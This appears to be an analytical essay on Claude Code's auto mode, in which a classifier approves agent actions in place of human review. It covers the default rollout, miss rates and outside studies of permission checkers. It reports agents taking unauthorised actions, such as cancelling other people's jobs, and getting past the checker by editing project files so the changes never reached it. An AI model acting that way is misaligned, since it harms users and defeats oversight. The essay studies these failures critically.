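Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, of which 63 do serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions, but they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total and 2,625 auto mode sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions is then 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. This could happen if, for instance, blocked actions made harmless auto mode sessions look suspicious.

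Some biases may favour manual approval instead. Auto mode sessions are probably longer, so the agent has more opportunities to do harm in each one. Anthropic could have resolved much of this uncertainty by giving the new default to a random half of accounts and measuring harm in a random sample of all their sessions.

### From research preview to default

Claude Code's auto mode went from research preview to default in less than five months. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the preview for the Team plan on 24 March and recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode reached the Pro plan in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026), and all users in July. Hall's *PSA* (2026), on the technology site 9to5Mac, reported that it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August.

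In October Anthropic said it was extending the default to most Claude apps on those plans. By 12 November, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Sessions run from scripts and sessions set up to comply with US health privacy law still started with manual approval.

Anthropic's advice about risky work changed much less. In March it said auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure and was arguably a step backwards for someone who already checked every action carefully. When it announced the new default in August, it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

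The default and the advice are compatible if users change modes when the stakes rise, as Kunsman does. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, also returns to manual approval when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him. But both are enthusiastic customers in a promotional article. A default most affects people who never think about their settings, and they are also the least likely to switch modes before touching a live database. An employer can partly solve this by requiring approval for particular tools in every mode.

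The advice also assumes that people review carefully once they have switched. Someone who sees ten prompts about a production database may well pay more attention than someone who has clicked through hundreds of routine ones, as advocates of selective review expect. Neither the trial nor the comparison of flagged sessions tested this.

### Dangerous actions that still pass

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, has criticised auto mode since its release. In March, Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so they may block an action on one occasion and allow it on another. He would rather run agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. In August he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial would still have passed, and called for more independent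 confirmation of the company's safety claims. But he agrees that people tire of confirming actions, and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly.

His point about inconsistency has some support. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had Claude Code's checker judge the same 24 unauthorised actions three times. It missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

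Whether the remaining 11% makes people worse off depends partly on how much more they let their agents do. If agents propose N dangerous actions and a check misses a share m of them, then

dangerous actions that get through = N·m

In the trial, the miss rate m was about 0.86 for the testers and 0.11 for auto mode. If a user as inattentive as the testers switched to auto mode, agents could take nearly eight times as many equally risky actions before more dangerous ones got through than when the user approved actions manually. For a careful user who misses only 20%, the limit would be 1.8 times as many. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers complete about 25% more pull requests, which suggests a modest increase in the number of actions, although a pull request can involve any number of them.

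A sandboxed agent still needs a checker. The sandbox can reliably keep the agent off the network, but it cannot determine whether the user wanted a particular file inside it deleted. Codex uses fixed limits for most actions and a reviewer for the exceptions, which partly provides what Willison wants. The reviewer still makes mistakes. It rejected 90.3% of the artificial overreaching actions in OpenAI's tests, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security.

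### What the agent and the checker both lack

Most of the favourable figures come from the companies that sell these agents. Both companies have also done adversarial testing and worked to fix the weaknesses it found. Outside researchers have reported much worse results, though on tasks they chose for their difficulty.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 requests, most of them deliberately ambiguous, such as cancelling old jobs when some belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorised actions. More than a third of the actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project. For example, when it could not find the command for cancelling a job, it could edit the file that listed the jobs. The classifier also missed 70% of the unauthorised actions it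 did examine, and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues do not think this contradicts Anthropic's figure of 17%, which came from accidental overreach in ordinary work.

One reason for such results may be that a company's agent and checker share blind spots. Yang and colleagues tested this with the same 128 tasks on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, whose checkers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of unauthorised actions. Replacing each checker with a stronger model from the same company did not reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Models from other companies did not solve the problem either. The best of ten set-ups still missed 29% of unauthorised actions and blocked 30% of authorised ones.

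The shared weakness came mostly from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke limits that did not appear in the user's request or in the results of earlier actions. If a user asks an agent to delete old files and means only her own, neither the agent nor the checker can know that unless she says so. Yang and colleagues therefore added a sentence to each request stating whose files, and which ones, the agent could change, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

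| Product | Unauthorised actions missed, original request | Unauthorised actions missed, limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | Authorised actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The agents also behaved better when they had the limits from the start. In 384 new runs, none of the three proposed an unauthorised action. But these limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often won't be. Stating the limits also did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and of medium risk, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage looked small or reversible.

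Before software could approve the invoices, someone at the company would have to write down which suppliers it may pay, up to what amount and against which purchase orders. This takes human judgment, but a person can set these rules once, before invoices start to queue, and revise them when circumstances change.

A checker may also lack information about what an action will do. The command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that runs each command in an isolated environment, examines what changed, and restores the earlier state if it rejects the result. The researchers tested it on tasks in which one of the project's own tools also deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks with auto mode's classifier and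 6.9% when the new checker replaced it. The new checker blocked only 2% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was harmless.

Wu and colleagues used models from other companies, so the 62.7% does not measure auto mode as Anthropic runs it. Their method also cannot undo sending an email, so they cut off the network during these trial runs. Still, the same model made much better decisions when it could see a command's effects, just as Yang's checkers did when they knew the user's limits.

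### Users who stop watching

Auto mode also changes how people supervise. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Zhou often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to, and he once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. If auto mode returns a problem to someone who has been away for hours, she may have little idea what the agent was doing or why the classifier blocked it. Mitchell and colleagues warn about this loss of situation awareness.

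She may also return to a false alarm. At Anthropic's false block rate of 0.4%, a session would reach 20 blocks after about 5,000 checked actions on average, even if the agent did nothing wrong. Vorwerck presents the blocks in roughly 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence that the classifier is useful, but at the same rate, a session with only 26 checked actions would have about a 10% chance of containing a false block. To tell whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would need to check whether the blocked actions were dangerous.

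Defenders of auto mode can reply that many users weren't paying close attention to the prompts before. Someone who approved every prompt by reflex loses little when the prompts stop, and can use the time to review the finished work. Nuro's engineers, for example, review the pull requests that their agents produce overnight. This review is a check on the code because the engineers can reject it before anyone uses it, but it comes too late to prevent a deleted database or a message to a customer. Evan Magnussen at the health technology company Garner Health has therefore set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

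Kunsman says that "you're still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for an engineer who chooses the mode to suit the job and checks the riskiest actions himself, but harder to defend for a user who never changed the default and wasn't asked about the action that caused the damage.
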